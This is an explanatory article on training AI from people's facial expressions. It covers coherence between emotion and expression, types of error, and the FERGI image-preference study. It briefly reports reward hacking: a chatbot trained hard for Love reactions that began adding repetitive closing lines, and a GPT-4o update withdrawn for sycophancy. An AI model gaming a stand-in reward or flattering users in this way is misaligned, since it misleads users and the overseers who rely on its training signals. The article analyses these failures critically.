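# Facial Expressions as Feedback: How Well They Reflect Preference and How Noisy They Are for Training AI

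## What facial feedback is and how it becomes a training signal

Facial feedback is the use of people's facial expressions as evidence of how much they like something, most often something a machine has produced. A camera films a person's face while they look at a picture, read an answer or watch a robot work. Software measures their smiles or frowns, and engineers use the measurements to train an AI system towards what the person seemed to like.

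In an early experiment, described in *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) showed people sketches from a drawing program and filmed their reactions by webcam. One viewer smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. If that smile means "more like this", the program should produce more scribbles. But people in the study also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces in the webcam feed. The smile alone doesn't show which of these caused it, so whoever builds the training system has to choose a rule for interpreting it.

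### Why anyone wants the signal

Developers of chatbots and image generators learn what people want mainly from explicit feedback, which is any judgement people give on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a ranking or a choice between two outputs. Much of it comes from paid annotators, whose time is expensive. Users could provide it for free, but few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that in nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper attributes this to developers having little motivation to interrupt their work. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower rate for Meta's chatbot, where about 0.1% of messages receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply.

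The feedback that the few responding users give does not fairly represent all conversations. Love reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and chats where the user is bonding with the AI, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier research that found thumbs and short replies tend to be coarse accept-or-reject judgements. Asking for ratings more often may not help, because frequent requests can make users less satisfied, according to earlier evidence cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026).

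People make facial expressions without being asked for feedback. Jaques and colleagues class these expressions, along with tone of voice and head movements, as implicit social feedback, which means reactions people give off without intending to instruct the system. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe such reactions as abundant and say they take no effort to give, but expect them to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret. Recording facial expressions still requires a camera pointed at the user's face, and Cui and colleagues list capturing reactions without consent among the risks of their method.

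Researchers use the word "implicit" loosely. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) applies it to follow-up messages, such as a request to add a missing axis label. Chang and colleagues apply it to mouse movements and gaze. Han and colleagues even apply it to Love reactions, which users leave by pressing and holding a message. Under the definition above, these reactions are explicit feedback because users give them on purpose.

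### From muscles to scores

Researchers mostly measure facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression down into numbered muscle movements called action units (AUs). AU4 lowers the brow, AU9 wrinkles the nose, and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Trained people can code these by eye, frame by frame, on an intensity scale from 0 to 5. An expression classifier is software that has learned from thousands of hand-coded frames to do the same job automatically.

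Some classifiers instead output emotion labels such as "amusement" or "sadness", which are inferences about what the person feels rather than descriptions of the face like "AU12 at intensity 3". Other systems reduce the face to valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) feed a set of action units into a small neural network and call its output a valence score.

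The score then has to train something. The usual go-between is a reward model, a model that predicts how much people value an output and whose score guides the training of another model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the standard version in their account of Meta's social chatbots. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other:

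P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual preferences as probable as possible. Han and colleagues don't use pairs, and their reward model instead estimates the probability that a response will receive a Love reaction. The next step is much the same in both cases. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the language model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Facial feedback replaces the annotator's choice or the emoji with a measurement of somebody's face.

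A simple way to judge such a measurement is pair accuracy, which is how often the signal picks the item a person preferred out of two. Guessing gives 50%. A viewer who ranks five images from best to worst provides ten pairs, so test data build up quickly. High pair accuracy alone does not justify using a camera, because software may be able to predict the same preferences from the text or image without it. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a signal adds to a prediction beyond other available information.

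### Four things "preference" can mean

A preference is what a person would choose or judge better. It can be measured by how much the person enjoys something in the moment, how they rate it, whether they choose it over an alternative, or whether they are glad or sorry about it later. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly distinguishes an AI system that follows the preferences people reveal in their behaviour from one that follows their ideal preferences or their interests.

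*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. Judging by what the guest ate, the host should refill the bowl, but on reflection the guest may not want that. If the host went by the guest's face instead, the same mistake could occur, because each chip may well bring a flash of pleasure, and the host would see the pleasure but not the regret. With a bowl of salad, the guest's eating, expression and considered view might all agree, so this kind of error is easy to overlook in tests on harmless material.

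Something similar happened with explicit feedback rather than faces in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o within days because the model had become flattering and too agreeable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to giving short-term feedback too much weight. Small-scale tests before release had suggested that users liked the new version.

Two more recent papers try to measure or define the later judgement. *RLHS* (2025) notes that a person who rates an interaction immediately is partly guessing how things will turn out, and that the AI may have influenced the guess. It therefore collects the rating after showing the person a simulated outcome. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports a course of events when judging it by their later preferences. The paper acknowledges that the answer can depend on which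 later time is chosen.

An expression that lasts a few seconds is most likely to track momentary pleasure and very unlikely to track a judgement the person has not yet made. Anyone claiming that faces "reflect preference" therefore needs to say how preference was measured, which varies between studies. Feng and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 and a ranking. Jaques and colleagues collected quality ratings and, at the end, choices between two sketches. Cui and colleagues tied each viewer's pay to the earnings of a simulated taxi instead of asking for opinions, so viewers had a reason to want the taxi to pick up passengers and avoid parked cars.

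### The chain and where it breaks

The whole path runs as follows:

preference → felt reaction → facial movement → image → classifier output → attribution to an item → reward → trained model

Only the later stages can be observed. Cui and colleagues model this by treating the person's reward function as hidden, so the learning system has to infer it from the reactions it records.

The first error can arise before the face moves, because feelings do not always follow the quality of the item. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer that they do not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. The expression may then fail to match the feeling. Psychologists use the term "coherence" for how closely a person's facial movements follow the emotion the person reports. Coherence is lost when someone smiles out of frustration, or smiles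 on purpose to influence a system that they know adapts to smiles.

The camera then has to capture the movement. If a viewer turns away or covers their mouth, there is little to measure. Feng and colleagues discard frames in which the head is turned too far or the software has low confidence that it has detected a face, and they discard the whole clip if this removes more than 20% of its frames. Software can also misread a clear image. Some spontaneous expressions involve only slight movements and last less than half a second, and classifiers trained on posed or exaggerated faces can miss them.

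Even when the classifier correctly detects a smile, it can be hard to tell what the person smiled at. People react late, or early when they can see what is coming, and there are usually other things in the room they could be reacting to. Cui and colleagues match each event with a window of time that extends past it to allow for slow reactions, but a smile that arrives after the window closes may be counted towards the next event. Expressions can also be affected by confounds, which are anything other than preference that changes the measured expression. For example, the viewers who smiled at themselves in the webcam feed would seem to be smiling at the sketch if the system didn't account for this.

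Turning an expression into a reward also requires deciding what value to give each facial movement. Feng and colleagues reduce five seconds of video to one number per action unit, the highest intensity in the clip minus the intensity in its first tenth of a second. This number measures the size of the reaction but not whether it should raise or lower the reward. Jaques and colleagues counted a look of concentration against a sketch, which suits doodles of cats and crabs. The same rule would penalize a difficult essay for holding a reader's attention.

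The last link is the training itself. Han and colleagues found that when they trained their chatbot hard to get Love reactions, it began to add repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is over-optimisation, which means training so hard on a stand-in measure that its score rises while the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Improving one link does not fix the faults in the others, so a sharper camera or a better classifier would not prevent over-optimisation, just as neither would stop people from sometimes smiling when they are frustrated.

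### Random and systematic error

Errors enter at every step, and whether they are random or systematic matters more than their total size. Random errors, such as those caused by a stray thought or a flicker in the lighting, are unrelated to the content shown. They raise the score as often as they lower it, so they average out as data grow. Systematic errors shift the score in the same direction for certain content, people or conditions, and more data do not remove them.

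Suppose viewers' true liking for drawing A is 6 on a ten-point scale, and for drawing B it is 5. One possible facial score is off by 2 points on every viewing, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. Another is exact for A but always 1.5 points too high for B, because B shows a cat with a silly face that makes people laugh without making them like the drawing more.

| | Drawing A | Drawing B |
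|---|---|---|
| True liking | 6 | 5 |
| Random error, one viewer | 4 or 8 | 3 or 7 |
| Random error, average of 100 viewers | close to 6 | close to 5 |
| Systematic error, any number of viewers | 6 | 6.5 |

With random error, one viewer's scores put A ahead three times out of four, and averaging the scores of a hundred viewers gives the wrong order less than once in a thousand tries. The systematic error puts B ahead every time, however many viewers are averaged. Yet its mean squared error, the usual measure of error, is only about 1.1, compared with 4 for the random error.

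Training makes this worse, because a model rewarded on the second score can reliably earn more by drawing sillier cats. Random error gives the model no such direction, but it does mean that training needs more data, and formulas for noisy labels can express how much.

An error's effect can also depend on how the comparison is made. Some people's resting faces look like a slight smile. When one such person views both A and B, the apparent smile raises both scores equally and doesn't change their order. If cheerful-looking people happen to see mostly B, it gives B a systematic advantage. Jaques and colleagues guard against this by measuring each expression against the viewer's own average. That correction doesn't remove the error caused by the silly cat, because viewers really do laugh more when the cat appears.

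Pair accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A signal with 75% accuracy may be right three times out of four on every pair, or always right on three-quarters of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Adding more viewers per item moves accuracy towards 100% in the first case but leaves it at 75% in the second.

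## How closely facial movement follows felt emotion

Any system that learns from faces depends on people's faces moving with their feelings. Psychologists have tested this in laboratories since the 1920s, usually by showing people something funny, disgusting or frightening, asking what they felt, and comparing their answers with their facial movements. These experiments measure emotions rather than preferences, so they test only part of the link between liking something and smiling at it. Psychologists also disagree about why faces move, and the answer affects how engineers can get a better signal.

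### Three accounts of facial expression

Basic emotion theory, best known from the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that emotions such as happiness, anger and disgust each come with a typical set of facial movements that evolved and that people everywhere share. The theory allows some variation between occasions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) explains that its supporters attribute larger departures to something separate from the emotion, such as a social rule against showing anger. If the theory is right, a viewer who enjoys a picture should usually smile, unless the enjoyment is too weak or the viewer suppresses the smile. An engineer could then improve the signal by letting people watch alone, showing them material that produces strong feelings, and using equipment that detects slight movements.

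Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli instead treat expressions as social signals. In this view, which psychologists call behavioural ecology, people smile or scowl to influence whoever is watching. Someone alone with a screen may like a picture very much without smiling, because there is nobody to smile at, while someone sitting next to a friend may smile at a picture they find dull. Users might smile more at a robot or chatbot that they treat as a companion, but some of those smiles would be meant for the machine and so would be closer to explicit feedback.

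Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author of the 2019 review, is the best-known defender of the constructionist view. Constructionists hold that a word like "happiness" covers many different episodes, and that people move their faces in ways that suit the situation. An angry person may scowl, smile politely or show nothing. On this view, a face can still be informative to someone who knows the person and the circumstances, but no emotion has a fixed expression. An engineer would have to learn what a movement means in each setting, and could not assume that a smile at a cartoon means the same as a smile at tax advice. Some constructionists expect people's responses to follow pleasantness more consistently than categories such as anger or fear. If so, a valence score should work better than an emotion label.

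Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, argue that these predictions differ less once we consider the theorists' own qualifications. Ekman expected large differences between individuals. Constructionists accept that some situations, such as meeting a dangerous animal, call for a feeling and a matching reaction at the same time. Both sides can therefore expect a loose link that varies with the person, the emotion and the setting, so finding one does not show which theory is right. An engineer can use a loose link without knowing its cause, but the cause matters for strengthening it. Having people watch alone should strengthen the link if they hide their feelings around others, but weaken it if they smile mainly for company.

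### Reliability and specificity

Barrett and colleagues call it a "reverse inference" when someone sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy. They set four criteria for making such an inference:

- **Reliability:** people who feel the emotion make the expression often.
- **Specificity:** people rarely make the expression when they do not feel that emotion.
- **Generalizability:** both of these hold across studies, situations and populations.
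- **Validity:** the person really was in the emotional state that the researchers assumed.

Researchers have trouble checking whether facial movements match felt emotion because no objective test identifies an emotion. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Most studies therefore rely on asking people how they feel.

Barrett and colleagues count reliability and specificity rates of 70% or more as strong evidence, 41–69% as moderate, 20–40% as weak and anything lower as no support. These thresholds come from research on how well people recognise emotions in photographs of faces, so applying them to how often people make an expression is a matter of judgement.

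A signal can be highly reliable and still be misleading. In the invented counts below, a viewer looks at 1,000 generated pictures and likes 300 of them.

| Reaction | Liked pictures (300) | Other pictures (700) | Share of these reactions that fall on liked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 210 | 280 | 43% |
| Laughs aloud | 60 | 14 | 81% |

The viewer smiles at 70% of the pictures they like, which counts as strong reliability. But they like only 30% of the pictures and smile at 40% of the rest, so most of their smiles are at pictures they don't like. A smile raises the chance that they like a picture from 30% to only 43%. Laughter is much less reliable, since the viewer laughs at only a fifth of the pictures they like, but it is far stronger evidence of liking when it occurs.

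A system that gave one point of reward for every smile would give more than half its points to pictures the viewer didn't like. Comparing pictures in pairs helps. When one picture in a pair is liked and the other isn't, viewers smile at exactly one of them 54% of the time, and in 78% of those cases it is the liked one. Guessing at random on the remaining pairs brings overall accuracy to 65%. Viewers laugh at exactly one picture in only 21% of pairs, but in 92% of those cases it is the liked one, so overall accuracy is 59% with random guesses for the rest. A developer with plenty of footage might still prefer to use only laughs, though the model would then learn mostly about funny pictures.

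How reliably a smile indicates liking also depends on how many of the pictures the viewer likes. If the generator improves until the viewer likes 700 out of 1,000, and they still smile at liked and disliked pictures at the same rates as before, 80% of their smiles will fall on liked pictures. A developer therefore cannot assume that either the 43% or the 80% will hold for other material.

Specificity is the less studied of the two. Barrett and colleagues list it as unknown for adults in developed countries, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. The cases they do describe suggest that it is low. For example, people can deliberately make a "Duchenne" smile, which combines raised lip corners (AU12) with raised cheeks (AU6), when they are not happy, and they often do so to signal friendliness or submission. Psychologists long thought this smile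 was a spontaneous sign of real enjoyment.

Crivelli and colleagues looked for this smile on judo fighters who had just won a match, and found it on 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did. This supports the social-signal account, but presumably almost all the winners were happy, which leaves little variation in happiness to predict smiling. The result is better evidence that happy people often don't smile than that happiness has no effect on smiling.

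### The dispute over the average

The largest attempt to put a number on the link is a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of earlier studies, by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* It covers happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise, and gives three averages:

- **.13 for full expressions.** People who felt an emotion showed the complete set of predicted movements about 13 times in 100.
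- **.23 when partial expressions count too.** For surprise, this could mean raised eyebrows without a dropped jaw.
- **.30 for the correlation between intensities.** This compares how strongly people said they felt the emotion with how strongly their faces showed it. A correlation of 0 means that the two are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.

The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

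Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They calculate that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also argue that the true figure is higher, because Durán and Fernández-Dols wrongly excluded studies that compare the same person's reactions at different times, and wrongly left studies of amusement out of the main analyses of happiness.

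Part of this disagreement is about what to compare the number with. Witkower and colleagues compare it with what psychologists usually find, and Durán and Fernández-Dols with what a dependable signal would need. It helps to convert the correlation into pair accuracy. If both intensities follow a bell curve, a correlation of r gives a pair accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. For r = .30 this comes to 60%. Given two people, the one with the stronger expression will be the one who felt more in six cases out of ten. That can be a large effect by the standards of social psychology and still be a poor way to read one person's face.

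Neither side's preferred number measures quite what matters for training. The .13 is the least relevant, because a reward model can learn from a partial expression, such as a slight smile or a single lowered brow. The .30 is closer, but it mainly describes differences between people, while a system that learns from reactions usually has to decide which of two items the same person liked more. None of the three averages measures specificity, which an earlier version of the meta-analysis could not assess either, according to Barrett and colleagues. The averages also don't show how much of the weakness is random error and how much is systematic.

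Tracy had already objected to Barrett's review on related grounds. *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a commentary in which she and her co-authors say most scientists agree that expressions are meaningful even if they don't correspond one to one with six emotions. They recommend measuring the voice, head and body along with the face, which would add information to a training signal but would also require recording more of the user.

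### Comparing people with themselves

Mauss and colleagues support Witkower and colleagues' objection to excluding within-person studies. They argue that researchers should measure coherence within one person over time, because comparisons between people mix in differences unrelated to the emotion. In one of their illustrations, the person who feels the most at a given moment shows the least in their behaviour, but that behaviour still becomes stronger as the feeling grows. A within-person measure detects this link, whereas comparing people at that moment would suggest that behaviour doesn't follow feeling. Averaging each person's reactions over a whole film also hides the moments when feeling and behaviour don't match.

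The difference is clear for amusement. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviews laboratory studies in which overall amusement correlated with smiling or laughter at about .32 to .57 when researchers compared people with each other, and at .56 to .73 when they compared responses within the same person.

To measure coherence, Mauss and colleagues recommend sampling once a second, allowing the face to lead or lag the feeling by up to ten seconds, and using the lag that gives the highest correlation. This is reasonable for studying emotion, but it makes the link look stronger than it would be in a training system. Picking the best of about twenty lags will produce some correlation even between unrelated recordings. Mauss and colleagues suggest comparing the result with random pairings to estimate how much of it is due to chance. A training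 system also has no running self-report to match against, so it must use a lag chosen in advance.

Facial expressions may also track feelings less closely in AI training than in experiments, because experiments use material chosen to make people feel very different things, and two answers from the same chatbot may differ much less. Suppose amusement and smiling correlate at .65 for a set of films, which corresponds to a pair accuracy of 73%. If a new set of items varies only half as much in how funny people find it, and people's faces are as noisy as before, the correlation falls to about .39 and pair accuracy to 63%. This problem grows as a model improves during training, because its outputs become more alike in quality.

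A simple way to measure changes within a person is to subtract the facial reading taken just before the item appeared. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) tests this with 88 people who looked at images of dogs and could donate money. The correction brought the software's scores closer to the emotions people reported and strengthened the link between their facial valence and how much they gave. Jaques and colleagues made a similar correction using each viewer's average.

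The donors gave more when they felt worse. A system that treated positive valence as approval would have rated the pictures that led people to give the most lower, even if it had read every face correctly. A donation is a choice, though whether it counts as liking the picture is debatable.

### Amusement compared with other emotions

The other objection from Witkower and colleagues concerns amusement, which is unusual. The table gives average within-person correlations from the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues review, and the pair accuracy each implies under the formula above.

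| Feeling and setting | Correlation with the face | Implied pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement at jokes, cartoons and films | .56 to .73 | 69% to 76% |
| Surprise | .46 | 65% |
| Disgust, with expressions coded from video | .20 to .35 | 56% to 61% |
| Pleasure at pictures, both sexes | about .30 | 60% |
| Pleasure at sounds | about .20 | 56% |
| Anger at imagined scenes | .19 | 56% |
| Pleasure at words | about .10 | 53% |

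The pleasure rows and the anger row come from electrodes on the skin over facial muscles, which can detect contractions too small to see, so a camera would not necessarily do better. The table omits sadness because the results conflict. One study found a correlation of .74 between felt sadness and observers' ratings of sad faces, but Reisenzein and colleagues point out that viewers were watching a film of a crying woman and may simply have been mimicking her. In another study, the correlation between self-rated sadness at imagined scenes and brow activity was only .24.

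The share of people who react at all follows a similar pattern. A single joke made 57% of people smile on average, an unexpected funny event made 90% smile or laugh, and a clowning experimenter got a Duchenne smile from everyone. Between 0% and 7.6% of people showed a complete expression of surprise, depending on the study. When a child cheated other children out of a prize, an average of 4% of the cheated children showed an angry expression.

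For training AI, results from funny material are a poor guide to other material. Sketches of cats and crabs are close to the best case. Faces give a much weaker signal of pleasure at pictures in general, and for words the signal is barely better than guessing. Reading isolated words is very different from reading a useful answer, but nothing in these studies suggests that people's faces will show how much they value a correct explanation.

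Averaging over viewers can partly make up for the weak correlation between facial movement and felt pleasure. At a correlation of .30, predictions based on one viewer's face identify the more pleasant of two pictures 60% of the time. Averaging ten viewers would raise this to about 75%, provided they all feel the same way about the pictures and their facial errors are unrelated to one another. Preference is less directly linked to the face than pleasure is. If felt pleasure correlated with later choices at .6, and the face were connected to those choices only through pleasure, the correlation between face and choice would be .18, and predictions from one viewer's face would identify the preferred picture 56% of the time.

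Basic emotion theory attributes weak links between feeling and expression to emotions that were too faint to show or that people were hiding. Reisenzein and colleagues think these explanations account for some cases but not for the general pattern. Some of the studies induced fairly strong emotions, and muscle recordings, though more sensitive, tended to give lower correlations than visible expressions did. Direct tests found that the link grew stronger with the intensity of the feeling for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness. Even when people were alone, the links for emotions other than amusement were usually weak. The theory seems to imply that engineers could get a better signal with stronger material, private viewing and finer measurement, but these findings give little reason to expect a large improvement outside comedy.

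The social-signal account fits amusement better than it fits surprise or disgust. People smile and laugh more in company, particularly with a friend, even if they don't feel any more amused. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that coherence for amusement may be high, even in people watching alone, because most humour is itself social. But company makes no difference to expressions of surprise, and it sometimes increases and sometimes reduces expressions of disgust. Reisenzein and colleagues conclude in their review that none of the rival theories explains the whole pattern.

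### The same movement in different situations

A lowered brow (AU4) can accompany several different emotions. Of the facial movements predicted for sadness, anger and fear, it appeared most often. It was also the most frequent reaction to disgusting things in one set of experiments, and some surprising events produced it as often as they produced raised eyebrows or other signs of surprise. Reisenzein and colleagues think this fits the idea that a lowered brow reflects something these states share, such as unpleasantness, a blocked goal or mental effort. A system could use it as a rough sign that something is wrong, but would also give lower scores to material that just takes effort.

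*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 photographs of professional actors playing out detailed scenes, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his motorcycle. One group of people, who did not see the photographs, rated how strongly each written scene evoked 13 emotions. Three experts coded the actors' facial movements as action units. The researchers then measured how closely each face matched the predicted expression by doubling the number of action units they shared and dividing by the total number in both, so a perfect match scores 1.

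Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. The researchers, who include Barrett, also grouped the scenes by their emotional profiles and looked for shared expressions within each group. In one group, the faces consistently combined raised lip corners, raised cheeks and tightened eyelids, which most people would call a happy smile, but the scenes involved interest, pride and surprise as well as happiness.

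The study tests how skilled people portray emotions. It didn't measure what the actors felt, and still photographs don't capture the timing of an expression. The results are still evidence against classifiers that expect one fixed face per emotion, because the actors used many different expressions for the same emotion even though they had good reason to make their feelings readable. A second group of raters also judged the faces differently depending on the scene that accompanied the photograph.

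However, a learned model does not have to assume that each emotion has a fixed expression. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network to analyze 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to emotional material, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the experiences people reported. This suggests that faces convey more than the six traditional emotions, and that a reward model could learn some of this information directly from reactions. Still, distinguishing groups of experiences across thousands of videos is much easier than telling from one person's face which of two similar outputs they preferred.

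### Age and sex

Coherence also differs between groups of people. The opinion article *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (2024) reviews the three studies that had compared older and younger adults. One used five film clips and found that brow activity tracked unpleasant feelings less closely in older people. Another used flavoured gels and found that older people had a weaker link between pleasantness and activity in a chewing muscle, which would be hard to measure with a webcam. The third found no age difference, but it asked people how activated they felt rather than how pleasant the feeling was, and earlier research had tied facial movements to pleasantness.

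Less expressive faces probably don't explain the weaker coherence between older people's expressions and feelings, because an earlier review found no overall age difference in spontaneous expressions. The article proposes, as speculation, that weaker coherence may help older people cope with their emotions. Whatever the cause, a system that treated everybody's frown as equally informative would detect older users' displeasure less accurately, so it would adapt better to younger users even if both groups used it equally often.

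Sex differences in how closely facial expressions match reported feelings depend on the emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues showed joyful, sad, anxiety-inducing and neutral videos to 148 Korean adults and measured their expressions with commercial software. Facial expressions agreed well with reported joy in both sexes, but agreement for sadness was weak or absent, and agreement for anxiety depended on the person's sex. Women smiled more than men at the joyful videos while reporting similar levels of joy. They reported more sadness than men at the sad videos, but their facial expressions showed no corresponding difference.

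Some earlier results also suggest that facial movement follows felt emotion more closely in women. In one of the picture studies that Reisenzein and colleagues review, pleasure correlated with activity in the smiling muscle at .36 for women and .04 for men. *Sex differences in emotional concordance* reports stronger coupling in women too, though its psychophysiological measures are broader than facial expression. But in the same picture study, displeasure correlated with brow activity slightly more strongly in men (.40) than in women (.29), so it would be too simple to say that women's faces are generally easier to read.

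The women smiled more than the men at the same level of joy, which creates systematic error in training data whenever women and men view different outputs. Subtracting each person's average expression does not fully correct this, because the women's expressions also changed more in response to enjoyable material. Dividing each person's reactions by their usual size would help with joy, because facial expressions do track how much joy people feel. Expressions may have almost no link to felt sadness, so rescaling would probably not help there, and a developer would have to ask people how they felt.

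## How well facial reactions predict what people like

Developers who train AI on facial expressions want to know what people prefer, and don't need to know exactly what they feel. In several studies, researchers have therefore filmed people looking at pictures, watching adverts or tasting food, asked how much they liked each item, and measured how well their facial movements predicted the answers. Pair accuracy ranges from 59% to 82%, largely because the studies differ in what they used facial movements to predict.

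### Reactions to generated images

The test closest to AI training used FERGI (Facial Expression Reaction to Generated Images), a dataset that Feng and colleagues collected at the University of California San Diego. They recruited 39 people, who took part on their own computers for course credit, and kept the recordings of 33.

Each participant wrote a text prompt, such as "ghost hopping on a brown, hard table", and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 made five images from it. Before each image, the participant looked for five seconds at the prompt and a message that the image was coming, which gave the researchers a baseline recording of the face. The image appeared next for five seconds while a webcam recorded the reaction. The participant then rated the image from 1 to 7 and ticked any emotions they had felt. After rating all five images, they ranked them from best to worst. The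 576 prompts produced 2,880 images, but the generator blacked out 53 as possibly inappropriate, leaving 2,827.

The analysis covers fewer images than that. The ratings in the paper's charts add up to 2,203, so more than 600 are missing. Feng and colleagues don't say how many clips they discarded, but the likely cause is their rule against clips with too many frames of a turned or poorly detected face. The loss is larger for pairs. Five images per prompt could have given 5,760, but the final test used 3,734. About a third of the comparisons had no usable facial data, even though participants had checked their webcam picture before every set of images.

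The researchers then correlated the size of each facial movement with the rating and with how extreme the rating was, meaning its distance from the midpoint of 4.

| Facial movement | Correlation with rating | Correlation with extremity of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brow lowered (AU4) | −.18 | no clear link |
| Outer brow raised (AU2) | .09 | .11 |
| Nose wrinkled (AU9) | −.09 | no clear link |
| Lip corners pulled up (AU12) | .08 | .14 |
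| Inner brow raised (AU1) | no clear link | .10 |
| Upper eyelid raised (AU5) | no clear link | .08 |
| Lips stretched (AU20) | no clear link | .08 |

Smiling tracked how extreme a rating was more than how favorable it was. People smiled at images they loved, but also at some they thought were terrible, presumably because a badly botched picture can be funny. The emotions participants selected fit this explanation: people clearly smiled at images that amused them, while images that satisfied them reduced frowning and nose wrinkling without reliably increasing smiling. A system that rewarded smiles would therefore sometimes reward the generator for images people thought were terrible.

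Frowning was the better predictor of preference. One participant who had asked for a Renaissance painting of a gothic queen frowned at the result, rated it 2 and ranked it last of the five. Nose wrinkling is harder to use because it increased with amusement and surprise as well as disgust.

### Small p-values and weak predictions

Feng and colleagues describe these correlations as high, and the p-values are very small (below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the lowered brow). A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as large as the one observed if the two things were unrelated. It depends on both the strength of the link and the amount of data, so a weak link can have a tiny p-value in a large dataset.

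With 2,200 images, chance alone typically produces correlations of about .02 in either direction. A correlation of −.18 is more than eight times that size, so chance would be very unlikely to produce it. With only 100 images, chance would typically produce correlations of about .10, and the same −.18 would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance, even though frowning would predict liking equally well.

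The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. With the rating, this is about 3% for the lowered brow and under 1% for each of the other three movements linked to it. By the earlier formula for converting correlations to pair accuracy, picking the image with the weaker frown would be correct about 56% of the time, and picking the one with the bigger smile about 53%.

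The p-values are also too small. The standard calculation treats the 2,200 images as independent, but they came from 33 people, and each person's habits affect all of their clips. The frowning result would almost certainly remain significant after a correction for this, but the smaller correlations, whose p-values are closer to the threshold, might not.

### What the face adds to an image score

Software can combine several weak movements into one stronger signal. Feng and colleagues trained a small neural network on twelve action units to predict which of two images from the same prompt a participant had ranked higher. They always tested it on a person whose recordings they had left out of training, so the results measure how well it works on new people. They compared it with three existing models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2, which predict people's preferences from the prompt and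 image alone.

| Signal | Pair accuracy alone | With the face added |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 59.35% | |
| ImageReward | 60.47% | 65.21% |
| HPS v2 | 62.00% | 66.87% |
| PickScore | 63.28% | 66.28% |
| All three image models combined | 65.80% | 68.64% |

The 59.35% accuracy is close to the 60% we would expect from laboratory recordings of pleasure at pictures. It is slightly lower than the accuracy of each of the three image models, which had no information about the viewer. It also applies only to the pairs with usable video. If the system had to guess on the missing third, its accuracy would be about 56%.

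Even so, adding facial reactions to the three combined image models raised accuracy by 2.84 percentage points, or about 106 more correct pairs out of 3,734. Adding ImageReward and HPS v2 to PickScore raised it by 2.5 points, even though each of those models is more accurate than facial reactions alone. A weak signal can help this much if its mistakes fall on different pairs from the models' mistakes. The three image models tend to be right and wrong about the same pictures, so combining them helps less.

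We can check how separate the mistakes are. Suppose that a signal's score difference leans towards the preferred image by d standard deviations, with errors that follow a bell curve. Its pair accuracy is then Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 65.80% corresponds to a d of about 0.41, and 59.35% to about 0.24. If the errors of two signals are unrelated, the best combination has a strength of

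d = √(0.41² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.47

which gives an accuracy of about 68%. The measured 68.64% is slightly higher, so the errors of the face and the image models seem to have little in common. This makes sense. The image models learned what people in general prefer, while the face reflects one person's reaction to a picture that they had asked for themselves.

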